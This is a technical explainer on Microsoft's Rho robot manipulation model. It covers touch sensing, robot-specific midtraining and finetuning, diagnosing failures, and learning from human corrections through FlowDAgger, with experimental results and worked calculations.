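Some roboticists, including Rodney Brooks in a 2025 essay on the dexterity of humanoid robots, think that skilled handling is impossible without touch. Their main argument is that no amount of video captures the forces that a skilled hand controls. A model cannot learn from a film of someone turning a key how hard the person pressed. The T-Rex results lend this some support. EgoScale, a model pretrained on large amounts of first-person human video, scored 35% without touch on the 12 tasks, compared with 65% for T-Rex, though T-Rex had also trained on 100 hours of additional robot recordings.

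However, robots without touch sensors keep succeeding at tasks that were supposed to require touch. Using only cameras and the position of its arms, Rho inserted a plug in 26 of 30 trials, a better result than any version of the Toyota robot achieved, with or without touch. The two tests used different robots, plugs and models, so comparing them doesn't show how much touch helps. Rho's result does show that a good model with enough training can insert a plug without touch sensors.

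"Camera-only" describes the AI model, but the robot does respond to contact at a level below it. The FR3 Duo that inserted the plug uses impedance control, which makes an arm behave as if a spring connected it to its target position. If the plug meets the rim slightly off centre, the arm gives way a little instead of forcing it, and the socket can help guide the prongs in. Rho gets no direct information about that contact, so it cannot respond by backing off and trying a different angle unless something changes in the picture or in the arm's position.

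There is much better support for the claim that touch often helps when the contact is hidden or the pressure matters, given the same model and demonstrations, than for the claim that dexterity always needs touch. The stronger claim looks wrong for a task like this one, where the socket is visible and the arms can yield. More camera data might also close some of the gap. Nobody has compared adding touch with adding camera data at equal cost, and a company deciding between better sensors and more demonstrations would want that comparison.

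### A test for buyers

A company in the Rho-alpha early access programme could test whether touch is worth having by running the same tasks twice with the same model, once with the touch signal on and once with it masked. This test won't work on released versions of Rho, because they have no touch signal.

Masking needs some thought. If a model has always trained with touch, then feeding it zeros could confuse it, and it might do worse than a model that never had touch. Zeros might also mean "nothing is touching the fingers", which would be false information when the gripper is holding a plug. The Toyota team avoided this by training a separate model for each combination of sensors. A buyer should ideally run three versions:

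- the model with touch
- the same model with touch masked
- a model finetuned on the same demonstrations without touch

Comparing the first two shows whether the model uses the touch signal, and comparing the model with touch to the one finetuned without it shows how much the sensors help. If Microsoft does not let customers finetune a version without touch, the masked test is still useful, but a large drop in performance would not prove that the sensors are worth buying.

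The wrist cameras should stay on, since removing them makes touch look more valuable than it would be in use. One task should be something where touch should make no difference, such as placing a solid block. If the masked model fails at that, the masking has probably broken something. The other tasks should come from the buyer's own work and include some contact that the cameras can't see, such as with a connector behind a panel.

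Each version should start from the same set of object positions, and the operator should alternate between versions so that changes in lighting or wear affect them equally. Sixty trials of each version would usually be enough to tell a 50% success rate from a 70% one. Thirty would be too few to do so with any confidence, and smaller gaps need more than sixty. Recording how hard the robot pushes and how often it damages a part would also help, because a robot with touch might succeed no more often but break fewer sockets. The buyer should replace the touch pads halfway through and check whether the advantage remains, since the pads will need replacing in normal use.

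## Fitting the model to a robot and then to a task

Rho-base, the general model that comes out of pretraining, has trained on more than a dozen kinds of robot, but it still has to be adapted to a company's robot and learn the company's task before the company can use it. Most teams teach a VLA both at once, by finetuning it on demonstrations of the task. Bagaria and colleagues use two stages. In the first, called embodiment midtraining, the model trains on many tasks with a single type of robot. In the second, it learns the target task from a small set of demonstrations. Microsoft has already done the first stage for three robots, so their owners only have to do the second.

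### Why a new robot causes trouble

Although Rho specifies gripper positions rather than joint angles, the same command can produce different results on two robots. If the target is slightly below the surface of the table, an arm under impedance control presses on the table gently, while an arm that drives rigidly to its target presses much harder. Robots also differ in how quickly they respond and which positions they can reach at which angles.

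A few demonstrations of one task do not teach a model all this. In 150 demonstrations of plug insertion, the arms visit only a small part of the table. If someone then leaves the adapter in a corner, the model has to reach for it in a way it has never practised on that robot. Recordings of the same robot folding towels and setting tables would show the arms in many more places, even though they contain no plugs.

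### The procedure

1. **Choose a starting model.** If the robot matches one of the three robot-specific versions, start from that version. Otherwise, start from Rho-base.
2. **Midtrain, if necessary.** This applies only to someone starting from Rho-base who has a few hundred hours of varied recordings from the robot. The Rho team trained for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data.
3. **Record the target task.** The team used about 100 to 300 demonstrations for most of its real-robot tasks. They should cover all the places and angles in which the objects might appear.
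4. **Finetune.** The team trained for 50,000 updates on these demonstrations alone.

The table gives the settings for the FR3 Duo. The finetuning column describes the test-tube task, which is representative of the others.

| | Midtraining | Task finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data | About 280 hours, many tasks | About 300 demonstrations |
| Updates on images with text | 1 in 10 | None |
| Nvidia B200 processors | 8 | 4 |
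| Examples per update | 1,024 | 64 |
| Updates | 165,000 | 50,000 |
| Learning rate for Phi-Phy | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate for the action expert | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Midtraining changes Phi-Phy as gradually as pretraining did, but finetuning changes it at a rate a hundred times higher, without image-and-text data to maintain its general knowledge. A model finetuned to insert plugs may well lose some of its ability to follow other instructions, which hardly matters if the robot will only insert plugs. A user who wants one model for several tasks should pool the demonstrations for all of them, as the team did with the BusyBox.

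The number of midtraining updates does not fit well with "two epochs". At 30 recorded moments a second, two passes through 280 hours would give about 60 million examples, but the settings in the table give about 150 million robot examples. The number of updates is therefore the better basis for a midtraining budget.

### The three robots

| | YAM Box | UR AI Trainer | FR3 Duo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms | Two six-jointed YAM arms from I²RT | Two UR5e arms | Two seven-jointed Franka Research 3 arms |
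| Commands per second | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| How the arms follow a target | Joint positions | Impedance control | Impedance control |
| Real recordings | About 290 hours | About 260 hours | About 280 hours |
| Groups of related tasks | 65 | 28 | 19 |

All three robots have two-finger grippers, one camera overlooking the table and one on each wrist. The cameras come from different manufacturers. The UR AI Trainer's arms sit on tilted bases, so its software converts their positions to a shared set of axes.

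The YAM Box has the most varied data. Half of it comes from laboratories and half from everyday surroundings, and the tasks include loading batteries, winding cables, installing taps, folding clothes and putting earbuds in their case. The UR AI Trainer data is weighted towards workshop jobs such as packing tools, routing cables and wrapping objects to protect them, and it also includes the 36 hours of simulated runs. The FR3 Duo data includes cleaning surfaces, pouring, folding towels and inserting cables into computer ports.

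None of the datasets averages more than 15 hours per group of tasks. Bagaria and colleagues say this is generally too little for the model to succeed more than 90% of the time on a long, precise task. They spread the data across many tasks because this stage is meant to teach the model how the robot moves and what its cameras show.

### Half as many demonstrations in simulation

The team measured the benefit in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator with 50 two-armed tasks, using a pair of UR5e arms. They midtrained Rho-base on about 23,000 demonstrations of 45 of the tasks. They held back the other five: hanging up a mug, moving a stapler onto a pad, putting a burger and fries on a tray, passing a microphone from one hand to the other, and stacking three bowls.

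They then finetuned both the midtrained model and plain Rho-base on the five tasks together, for 40,000 updates each. The full set had 2,750 demonstrations, or 550 per task on average. They repeated the comparison with 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the set, or roughly 275, 138 and 69 demonstrations per task. They tested each finetuned model with 50 attempts at each task and averaged the results over three or four such rounds.

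Midtraining roughly halved the number of demonstrations needed. The midtrained model did as well with 25% of the data as Rho-base did with 50%. With 12.5%, it did 30% better than Rho-base. The advantage shrank with more demonstrations, because the model can also learn how the robot moves from a large enough set. The pattern was the same in a harder setting with clutter on the table and random changes to the lighting, background and table height.

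The halving is a useful rule of thumb, but it probably overstates how much the model gained from learning the robot. The 45 tasks and the five held-out tasks use the same simulator, RoboTwin, so midtraining also taught the model what the simulator's images look like. The robot was also not entirely new to Rho-base, because pretraining had included the UR AI Trainer, which has the same arms but different grippers. The team could have separated these effects by midtraining another copy on the same 45 tasks with a different robot.

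### Plug insertion on a real robot

For the real-robot test, the team returned to the FR3 Duo and the two-handed plug task. They finetuned three versions of Rho on the same demonstrations and gave each version 30 attempts.

| Midtraining | Successful insertions |
|---|---|
| None | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| One epoch | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Two epochs | 26 of 30 (87%) |

If midtraining had no effect, a gap as large as the one between the first and last rows would appear about one time in 25. This is fairly good evidence that two epochs help. The differences between neighbouring rows are small enough to be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that the second epoch was worthwhile.

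Much of the improvement came when the plug started near the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, or in an unusual position. Bagaria and colleagues suggest that midtraining had taught the model how the arms move through parts of the workspace missing from the plug demonstrations. The results fit this explanation, but the model may also have learned something about insertion, since its midtraining data included the similar task of pushing cables into computer ports. Repeating the experiment without those recordings would show how much they contributed.

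### Similar stages in other models

Other teams also train their models on one robot late in the process, but usually for a different purpose. According to Bagaria and colleagues, this is the last training stage for π0.5 and MolmoAct2, which are then expected to handle new situations on that robot without further training. Rho's midtraining instead prepares the model for another round of finetuning.

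In *MolmoAct2*, Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a general model and then quickly adapt it to each robot and use. The general training mixes robots, camera layouts and control rates, and they say that continuing it until the model was ready for every robot would take too long and cost too much. Two of the adapted versions, for one-armed robots, can run without further finetuning.

A second difference, according to Bagaria and colleagues, is that the developers of π0.5 and MolmoAct2 had included the target robot in pretraining, whereas the RoboTwin experiment shows that midtraining helps even without this. The claim is fair for that experiment, apart from the overlap in arms. But Rho's pretraining included data from all three robots for which Microsoft released versions, and the YAM Box midtraining set is a sample of the same recordings. For those robots, Rho's midtraining also focuses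 the model on data it has seen before.

*A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, 2026) is the closest precedent. The team, mostly at the Toyota Research Institute, had 523 hours of demonstrations covering 403 tasks on a pair of Franka arms. It compared training on all the data at once with training in two phases, the second of which always included the Franka data. Recordings from other robots helped most when they were used only in the first phase. Images with text were worth keeping in both phases, especially for following instructions and recognising unfamiliar objects. Rho's midtraining likewise drops the recordings from other robots and keeps the images and text.

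Lin and colleagues then finetuned their model on three long tasks, such as packing a string bag, using 200 demonstrations of each. The model got further through these tasks than one trained only on Franka data before finetuning. This supports varied training before specialisation, but it does not isolate the effect of a robot-specific stage, because both models had trained on the Franka data. The Rho experiments isolate that effect and cover several amounts of finetuning data.

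*Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) argues that a team with a robot-specific training stage can often skip general robot pretraining. In two RoboTwin tasks, training on many tasks from the simulator beat pretraining on many kinds of robot, by 38% to 20% for opening a laptop and 39% to 18% for lifting a pot. The model had trained on both tasks, so the result is little evidence of performance on new ones. The Rho team showed that pretraining helps when finetuning follows directly, but it did not try midtraining a model that had no robot pretraining.

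Xiaomi also ends its pretraining with data from real robots. After using the recordings from hand-held grippers, it trained its model on a mixture that included more than 7,200 hours from its own robots in real homes. That is about 25 times as much as any of Rho's midtraining sets, and it covers several robots at once.

The word "midtraining" can confuse readers comparing these projects. *EmbodiedMidtrain* (2026) uses it to mean extra training for the vision-language model before it learns any movements. The nearest equivalent in Rho is the physical grounding data used to build Phi-Phy.

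### One workshop, one robot, one task

A workshop that wants a pair of arms to plug adapters into power strips, and owns one of the three supported robots, should download the matching version of the model, record about 150 demonstrations and finetune on them. If each demonstration lasts half a minute, that is 75 minutes of recorded movement, though resetting the table between attempts will take longer.

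With any other robot, the workshop has to decide whether to midtrain Rho-base itself. For a single task, it would almost certainly do better to finetune Rho-base directly and record more demonstrations. Suppose the task would need 300 demonstrations without midtraining and 150 with it. Midtraining would then save 75 minutes of recording, but a dataset like the one for the FR3 Duo takes 280 hours to record, so the workshop would need more than 200 such tasks to get that time back. Midtraining would also need far more computing, since the midtraining run processed about 50 times as many examples as a finetuning run.

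The calculation changes for a company that runs many copies of one robot or often changes its tasks, and for anyone who already has the recordings. Someone with YAM arms in a different arrangement could use the dataset that Fang and colleagues released, which contains 720 hours of two-armed work recorded over two months on a setup costing less than $6,000. The movements are stored as joint angles, so the user would first have to convert them to gripper positions to match Rho's training. Perhaps 30 or 50 hours of varied recordings would give much of the benefit, but the Rho team did not test midtraining sets of different sizes.

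A robot may also resemble a supported one without matching it, such as two UR5e arms on a home-made frame. Nobody has published a test of Rho on such a robot. The workshop could finetune both Rho-UR-AI-Trainer and Rho-base on the same demonstrations and keep whichever works better. Rho-UR-AI-Trainer is likely to be the better starting point if the grippers, camera views and command rate are also close to those of the supported robot. If the cameras are in very different places, some of what it learned will be wrong for the new robot.

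A task can still be hard for the model after midtraining. After finetuning on about 150 demonstrations, Rho-UR-AI-Trainer packed the toolbox completely in only 14 of 30 attempts. The workshop can test whether more demonstrations would help by finetuning once on half of its set and once on all of it. If success rises clearly with the full set, recording more is likely to help. If success hardly changes, a fault in the setup may be keeping it low.

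### When the robot fails

The faults below can look alike in a single attempt, because the gripper misses in each case. They are easier to tell apart over several attempts from different starting positions. The Rho team observed the failures near the edge, but the other signs are inferences from how the system works.

| Fault | Likely sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the demonstrations | Succeeds in the middle of the table but fails near the edges or with objects at odd angles | Mark successes and failures on a plan of the table |
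| Target out of reach | The arm stops short at the same place every time | Steer the arm there by hand |
| Wrong normalisation | Movements are too long or too short everywhere, even in positions from the demonstrations | Run the model on a recorded demonstration and compare its movements with the operator's |
| Moved camera | The first approach misses to the same side each time | Lay a live picture over one from the demonstrations |
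| Swapped wrist cameras | One arm reacts to objects near the other | Wave a hand in front of each camera |

Normalisation is the scaling that the software applies to movements before training and reverses when the robot is working. For its FR3 Duo tasks, the team scaled each number using the mean and standard deviation from the task's demonstrations:

movement = model output × standard deviation + mean

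Suppose that, one second into a chunk, the gripper has moved forward by 4 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 2. An output of 0.5 then means 0.5 × 2 + 4 = 5 centimetres. If the software loads another task's mean of 8 and standard deviation of 4, the same output moves the gripper 10 centimetres forward. The model is working correctly, and more demonstrations would not help.

The robot's current position goes through similar scaling, which can cause a less obvious fault. If the left arm stayed within about a millimetre of one spot in every demonstration, the standard deviation for its position will be tiny. If someone later places that arm a centimetre away, the model receives a number about ten standard deviations from anything it trained on, and may move the other arm strangely. Varying the arms' starting positions during recording prevents this.

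Rho can probably tolerate a slightly shifted scene camera, since its training crops and rotates that view a little. A larger shift is more serious, as it was for π0.5 in Zhang and colleagues' tests on two-armed robots. The easiest remedy is to put the camera back, so it helps to mark its position before recording anything. Swapping cameras is also a risk, because a model can learn to rely on a particular view in each input. Fang and colleagues guard against this by shuffling camera order during pretraining.

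When the robot fails near the edge of the table, the workshop needs to check the robot before changing the model. If Rho commands a position beyond the FR3 Duo's joint limits, the controller substitutes one that the arm can reach, and the gripper ends up in the wrong place. If an operator can't steer the arm to the right position either, the workshop has to move the power strip. If the operator can, the demonstrations probably have a gap there, and a few dozen more from the failing positions will probably help more than the same number from the middle of the table. Another option is to have a person take over when the robot goes wrong, so that Rho can learn from the correction.

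## Improving the robot with human corrections

Microsoft's "VLA+" label refers to both touch and learning from people's corrections. Microsoft researchers have shown that Rho can learn from as few as 15 corrected attempts. They have published no such result for Rho-alpha, and Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether Rho-alpha can learn this way yet.

### What Microsoft has claimed

In its January announcement, as archived in March 2026, Microsoft Research wrote that it was "working toward" a Rho-alpha that keeps improving during deployment. In February, the product page on Microsoft's Azure labs site had almost the same text, but Microsoft wrote there that "our work enables" this improvement and that the model "can continue learning" from corrections. By June, Microsoft had rewritten the page to state that the model "learns continually" from teleoperation. Microsoft kept that wording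 in the July copy, where it also wrote that the robot can adapt to new tasks "without an explicit retraining cycle".

Completion of the feature doesn't explain these differences, because the stronger wording was already online in February. Microsoft Research may have toned down the announcement when it last edited it, on 26 January. Three days before that edit, TechTalks reported as fact that Rho-alpha continues to learn from people once deployed. The journalist may have taken this from a stronger original announcement, or may have interpreted the announcement that way. Microsoft has not published Rho-alpha's success rates before and after corrections, so only the cautious version is supported.

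In the January plug video, a person helps the robot recover during one attempt. The robot has learned from that help only if it does better the next time it starts from a similar position, with nobody touching the controls. The video contains no second attempt, so it doesn't show whether the robot learned.

### Why copied behaviour drifts

Like action chunks, human corrections are meant to keep a robot's small errors from building up. Each error leads to a situation less like the demonstrations, and researchers call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

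A rough calculation shows how much a robot's ability to recover from mistakes affects the time it spends off course. Suppose a task takes 50 decisions, and the robot has a 1% chance of going off course at each one. If it never recovers, it will spend about 11 of the 50 decisions off course on average. If it always recovers by the next decision, the average is only half a decision. For a task twice as long, the average rises to about 37 decisions without recovery and 1 with it.

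Recording more ordinary demonstrations is an inefficient way to teach a robot to recover from mistakes, because good operators seldom go off course and so seldom record a recovery. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a better method in 2011 called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). The robot runs its current model, and an expert supplies the right action for the situations the robot gets into. The model then trains on these examples together with the existing ones. The cycle repeats because the improved model will make different mistakes.

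People struggle to specify the right movement for a robot arm at every instant without controlling it. Later versions of DAgger, such as HG-DAgger in 2019, so let the operator watch and take over only when the robot is going wrong. Microsoft's method also works this way.

### Choosing the noise instead of changing the model

Ordinary DAgger retrains the model that generates the robot's movements. Retraining Rho, which has 5.2 billion parameters, would take a lot of computing and could damage what the model already does well. FlowDAgger, which Murray and colleagues published in July, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only its input noise.

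In the earlier example of carrying a plug round a lamp, flow matching turned a starting noise value of 1.0 into the right-hand route and −1.0 into the left-hand one, so choosing the noise determines the route. FlowDAgger trains a small network, the latent policy, to choose the noise based on the current camera images.

Bagaria and colleagues built a latent policy into Rho as an optional part. On the FR3 Duo, learning from corrections works as follows:

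1. The robot attempts the task while an operator watches with a 3D mouse.
2. When the robot starts to go wrong, the operator takes over and steers the arms.
3. The software gathers the movements the arms actually made into chunks. If the operator took over partway through a chunk, it contains some of the model's movements and some of the operator's.
4. The software runs each chunk backwards through the frozen action expert to find noise that would have produced it.
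5. As a check, it runs that noise forwards again. It discards the example if the mean squared difference from the original chunk is more than 0.001.
6. The latent policy trains on the remaining examples. Its input is the arms' position and an average of Phi-Phy's output over all the tokens. It has to predict the noise, and the loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the noise from step 4.
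7. On later attempts, the latent policy supplies the noise, and the action expert turns it into movements in the usual ten steps.

Rho's latent policy has three layers of 1,024 units each, or roughly 5 million parameters, about a thousandth of the whole model. The policy outputs noise for 16 movements, with 32 numbers for each, and keeps every number between −3 and 3. Random noise nearly always falls in that range too, so the action expert still receives the kind of input it was trained on.

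With only a few corrections to learn from, the latent policy could learn to handle those moments and do badly everywhere else. To prevent this, Murray and colleagues take half of each training batch from attempts that succeeded without help, together with the noise that produced them. The latent policy is then also trained to keep behaviour that already works.

### Running the action expert backwards

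Step 4 is the difficult part. When Rho generates a movement, each of its ten steps is:

new x = old x − 0.1 × v(old x)

Here v is the velocity that the action expert predicts. To go backwards, the software has to find the old x from the new one:

old x = new x + 0.1 × v(old x)

The unknown number is on both sides, because the velocity depends on the very value the software is looking for. (Murray and colleagues count time in the opposite direction, from noise at 0 to the movement at 1, so the signs in their equations are reversed.)

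A simple example is a network whose velocity is always twice its input, v(x) = 2x. One forward step of size 0.1 from 1.0 gives 1.0 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.8. The easiest way to go back is to use the velocity at 0.8, which gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.96. This misses the starting value of 1.0 because the forward step used the velocity at 1.0, not at 0.8.

FlowDAgger puts each answer back into the equation and calculates again, a procedure called fixed-point iteration:

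- 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.96
- 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.96 = 0.992
- 0.8 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.992 = 0.9984

The results approach 1.0, and each round leaves a fifth of the previous error, because 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. More generally, the method will converge if the step size times L is less than 1, where L is the fastest rate at which the velocity can change as x changes.

An error of 0.04 matters because Rho has to undo ten steps. In this example, ten forward steps turn 1.0 into 0.107. Reversing each step without iteration gets back only to 0.66, while five rounds of iteration per step get back to 0.999. Image generators often take hundreds of much smaller steps, so reversing without iteration is usually accurate enough for them. Rho used five rounds per step in simulation and three on the FR3 Duo.

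Murray and colleagues tested how much the accuracy of the inversion matters, using π0.5 and a simulated assembly task. With single reverse steps, the typical error in the reconstructed movements was about 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1. Iteration reduced the error to 0.04 but increased the time per chunk from 315 to 456 milliseconds. The robot succeeded 64% of the time before any corrections, 59% after training on the inaccurate noise, and 87% after training on the accurate noise. Training on good corrections can therefore make the robot worse if the inversion is inaccurate, which is presumably why the Rho team checks each example before using it.

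### Comparison with other ways of learning

Murray and colleagues compared FlowDAgger with four alternatives on twelve tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated one-armed tasks. Each method started from the same π0.5 model and had 50 more episodes per task to learn from:

- **Finetuning** used 50 ordinary demonstrations and changed the whole model.
- **LoRA-DAgger** used corrections, but trained small matrices that modify the model's weights.
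- **Residual correction** also used corrections. It kept the model frozen and trained a small network to add an adjustment to its movements.
- **Reward learning**, with a method called DSRL, adjusted the noise as FlowDAgger does. The robot practised alone, though, and received only a reward for success.

| Method | Average success (%) | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53 | – |
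| Reward learning | 55 | 2 |
| Residual correction | 64 | 11 |
| LoRA-DAgger | 68 | 15 |
| Finetuning | 71 | 18 |
| FlowDAgger | 78 | 25 |

FlowDAgger had the highest score on eight of the twelve tasks. LoRA-DAgger and residual correction learned from the same kind of corrections but improved much less, so FlowDAgger's advantage seems to come from adjusting the noise and not just from having a person step in. Residual correction had the highest score at locking a door, where a small, consistent adjustment was enough. It was unstable on other tasks, and at assembly it scored lower than the original model.

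The lead over finetuning is only seven points, and individual scores are less certain than the averages. At hammering, for example, FlowDAgger scored 84% in this comparison but 96% in the inversion test, apparently with the same settings.

The poor result for reward learning applies to training limited to 50 attempts. A robot practising alone has to find the right behaviour by chance before it can get a reward, and 50 attempts are seldom enough. In a simpler lifting task with a smaller model, the same method raised success from about 48% to 80%, compared with 97% for FlowDAgger. Reward learning also needs no operator, so it could be cheaper for a robot that can practise safely overnight.

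FlowDAgger also worked with Cosmos-Policy, the video-based model. Cosmos-Policy turns noise into predicted camera images as well as movements, so the noise contains more than 100,000 numbers. The team inverted the images and movements together, keeping the model's own predicted images and changing only the movements. To make the noise easier to predict, the latent policy outputs just 64 numbers, which the software expands to full size. On seven tasks, average success rose from 53% to 74%, compared with a rise from 53% to 79% for π0.5. This suggests that Rho's developers could keep the same correction method if they move to a video backbone.

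Murray and colleagues then tried FlowDAgger on real robots, with 30 trials for each score.

| Task | Before (%) | Finetuning (%) | FlowDAgger (%) | Extra episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 73 | 80 | 90 | 5 |
| Stack glassware | 26 | 53 | 76 | 5 |
| Push a BusyBox button | 60 | 73 | 73 | 10 |
| Move a BusyBox slider | 36 | 43 | 66 | 5 |
| Pull a BusyBox wire | 40 | 53 | 70 | 10 |
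| Stack Jenga blocks | 76 | 90 | 86 | 5 |
| Pack a toolbox | 13 | 63 | 80 | 10 |
| Insert a plug | 60 | 66 | 72 | 20 |

Average success rose from 48% to 65% with finetuning and to 77% with FlowDAgger. Each average covers 240 trials, so the gap between the two methods is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gaps on single tasks are too small to be strong evidence of a difference.

Plug insertion improved by only 12 points despite having the most corrections, while toolbox packing improved by 67 points with half as many. Perhaps the original model could already produce all the movements needed to pack a toolbox but selected the wrong ones, whereas the last few millimetres of an insertion need precision that choosing different noise may not provide.

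### Corrections on Rho

Bagaria and colleagues repeated the exercise with Rho, first in Meta-World. They gave Rho only limited training on the 50 tasks, to leave room for improvement, and then corrected it on six difficult ones. A scripted expert with access to the exact state of the simulation replaced the human operator. It took over at a random moment in each of 50 episodes per task and stayed in control until the episode ended.

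| Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | 45 | 78 |
| Pull with a stick | 58 | 78 |
| Pick an object out of a hole | 22 | 37 |
| Insert by hand | 73 | 86 |
| Hammer | 92 | 100 |
| Basketball | 55 | 61 |
| Average | 57.5 | 73.3 |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so the gain in basketball could be due to chance, but the average gain is unlikely to be. Unlike a person, an expert that takes over at random doesn't wait for a mistake, so it may spend much of its time on situations the robot could have handled.

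The more important test used the FR3 Duo. The team began with Rho models finetuned on 150 demonstrations for each of two tasks, inserting a plug and assembling a test tube. They chose ten hard starting positions for each task, with objects at the edge of the workspace or at unusual angles. A human operator then supervised 15 episodes per task and corrected the robot when necessary.

| Task | Successes before | Successes after | Progress before (%) | Progress after (%) |
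|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-tube assembly | 9 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 56.7 | 81.7 |
| Plug insertion | 20 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 83.3 | 96.7 |

The improvement is large for 15 episodes, a tenth of the number of demonstrations used in finetuning. Chance would rarely produce gaps this wide, although three trials from each of ten positions are weaker evidence than one trial from each of 30 positions.

Bagaria and colleagues collected the corrections on the same hard positions they used for testing. They acknowledge this and describe the experiment as a measure of how quickly Rho can adapt to a known weak spot. A workshop might need this if its robot kept missing plugs in one corner of the table. But they didn't report whether corrections in one corner help in another, or whether the robot still does as well in the middle of the table. They also didn't finetune a version of Rho on 15 ordinary demonstrations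 from the hard positions, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of FlowDAgger from that of having any data from those positions. The π0.5 experiments suggest that finetuning would have improved Rho less than FlowDAgger did.

The team trained the latent policy, saved it as a fixed checkpoint and tested that, so the robot did not learn during the scored trials. Testing a fixed checkpoint is good experimental practice, but it is not quite what "learns continually" suggests. Someone still has to collect corrections, run the training and decide whether the new version is better. Microsoft has not said whether Rho-alpha uses the same method. If it does, "without an explicit retraining cycle" could only mean that nobody retrains the large model.

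Rho's published average of 97.9% on the LIBERO benchmark also involved corrections. The team first finetuned the model on demonstrations, then adapted it with corrections from a scripted expert. In their design tests, Bagaria and colleagues report 98.3% on LIBERO for the finished model without mentioning corrections. The two figures may come from different procedures, but they provide no evidence that corrections helped on LIBERO, where Rho had almost no failures left to fix.

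### Do older skills survive?

A robot may forget how to pack a toolbox as it gets better at handling plugs. Kolobov raised this problem with TechTalks in January, warning that performance on tasks the robot isn't currently practising "may degrade, unless care is taken to combat this".

Murray and colleagues measured how much each method damaged the model's existing skills. They used each one to train π0.5 to hammer, then tested the model on five other tasks it had almost mastered beforehand. The table gives success rates as percentages.

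| Method | Hammer | Door | Drawer | Tap | Plate | Push | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 96 | 96 |
| FlowDAgger | 84 | 88 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 56 | 88 |
| Residual correction | 56 | 88 | 68 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 69 |
| LoRA-DAgger | 68 | 80 | 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 | 30 |
| Finetuning | 80 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Finetuning did almost as well as FlowDAgger at hammering but nearly eliminated the other skills. This is an extreme case because the finetuning data contained only hammering, unlike the pooled BusyBox demonstrations.

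FlowDAgger preserved the older skills much better, but not perfectly. Success at pushing fell from 96% to 56%, even though none of the original model's parameters had changed. This is probably because the latent policy had trained only on hammering, so it gave the frozen model unsuitable input noise in other scenes.

Switching off the latent policy and returning to random noise restores the original model exactly, so an operator could turn the policy on only for the task it was trained for, or keep a separate policy for each task. Finetuning can be undone only if the user has kept a copy of the old weights.

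The team ran this test on π0.5, and Bagaria and colleagues did not repeat it on Rho. Rho's latent policy works on the same principle, so Rho would probably retain its older skills about as well. However, a company that uses one Rho model for several tasks should retest all of them after each round of corrections.

### Updating the whole model from experience

Physical Intelligence took a different approach with π*0.6, which it released in November 2025. According to Bagaria and colleagues, the model's training method, RECAP, updates the VLA itself using a combination of demonstrations, attempts the robot made alone and attempts in which a person took over.

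To learn from attempts of mixed quality without copying the bad parts, RECAP first trains a value function, which estimates how well the task is likely to turn out from a given situation. A movement's advantage is the change in that estimate after the movement. Suppose a plug is jammed against the rim, and the estimated chance of success is 30%. If the robot backs off and the estimate rises to 50%, that movement has an advantage of 20 points. If it pushes harder and the estimate drops to 10%, the advantage is minus 20. The VLA trains on both movements with their advantage as an extra input. When the robot is working, the software sets that input to a high value so that the VLA produces movements like those that improved the estimate.

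RECAP uses much more of the robot's experience than FlowDAgger, which learns only from corrections and successful attempts. RECAP can also learn from attempts that failed without anyone stepping in. Because it changes the whole model, it can also teach movements that the original model could not produce.

Bagaria and colleagues point out that updating a full VLA takes a lot of computing power and may alter abilities the model learned earlier. FlowDAgger needs only about 8 GB of graphics memory for π0.5, no more than running the model does, so a single consumer graphics card is enough. It also doesn't rely on a value function, which could be wrong. Nobody has published a direct comparison of FlowDAgger and RECAP on the same robot and tasks. FlowDAgger looks better suited to a workshop with one robot and a few hours available, and RECAP to a company that collects experience from many robots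 and has the resources to retrain.

### What corrections cannot fix

The latent policy can only choose among movements that the frozen action expert can produce. For example, the network with v(x) = 2x shrinks every starting number to 0.107 of its original size over ten steps. Rho's latent policy keeps its starting numbers between −3 and 3, so the largest movement it could get from this network is about 0.32. A correction of 0.5 would need a starting value of 4.7, which is out of bounds, so the robot would fall short however many times the operator demonstrated the movement.

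The real action expert is far more flexible, but the same thing can happen if a task needs a movement unlike anything in its training, such as twisting a locking connector when it has only pushed plugs straight in. Murray and colleagues recommend collecting more data or changing the model's weights in such cases. A workshop may be able to spot the problem early. If the software keeps discarding an operator's corrections because the round trip through the action expert changes them too much, the model probably can't make that movement and needs finetuning on newly recorded demonstrations.

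The operator can also cause problems. Bagaria and colleagues warn that corrections must be timely and consistent, and FlowDAgger's design suggests what goes wrong when they aren't.

A late correction mixes the robot's bad movements with the operator's good ones. On the FR3 Duo, a chunk of 16 movements lasts about half a second. If the operator takes over after the tenth, the first ten are the robot's own, and the latent policy learns to reproduce them along with the correction. If the operator always waits until the plug has jammed, the robot gets practice at freeing a jammed plug but none at lining it up properly.

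Inconsistent corrections cause the lamp problem again, because the latent policy trains by ordinary regression. If one operator always steers the plug round the right of the lamp and another round the left, the corresponding noise values are 1.0 and −1.0, and the latent policy will learn to output a value near 0. In that example, a starting value of 0 sends the plug straight into the lamp. Operators should therefore agree on one way of handling each situation before they start.

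The latent policy also removes the randomness from Rho's movements, so the same picture and arm position always lead to the same chunk. This makes the robot more predictable, but if it gets stuck against a socket, it may repeat the same failed push, whereas random noise might eventually have produced a different one. An operator who notices this should correct the robot from the stuck position, because FlowDAgger improves behaviour only in the kinds of situation where someone has provided corrections.

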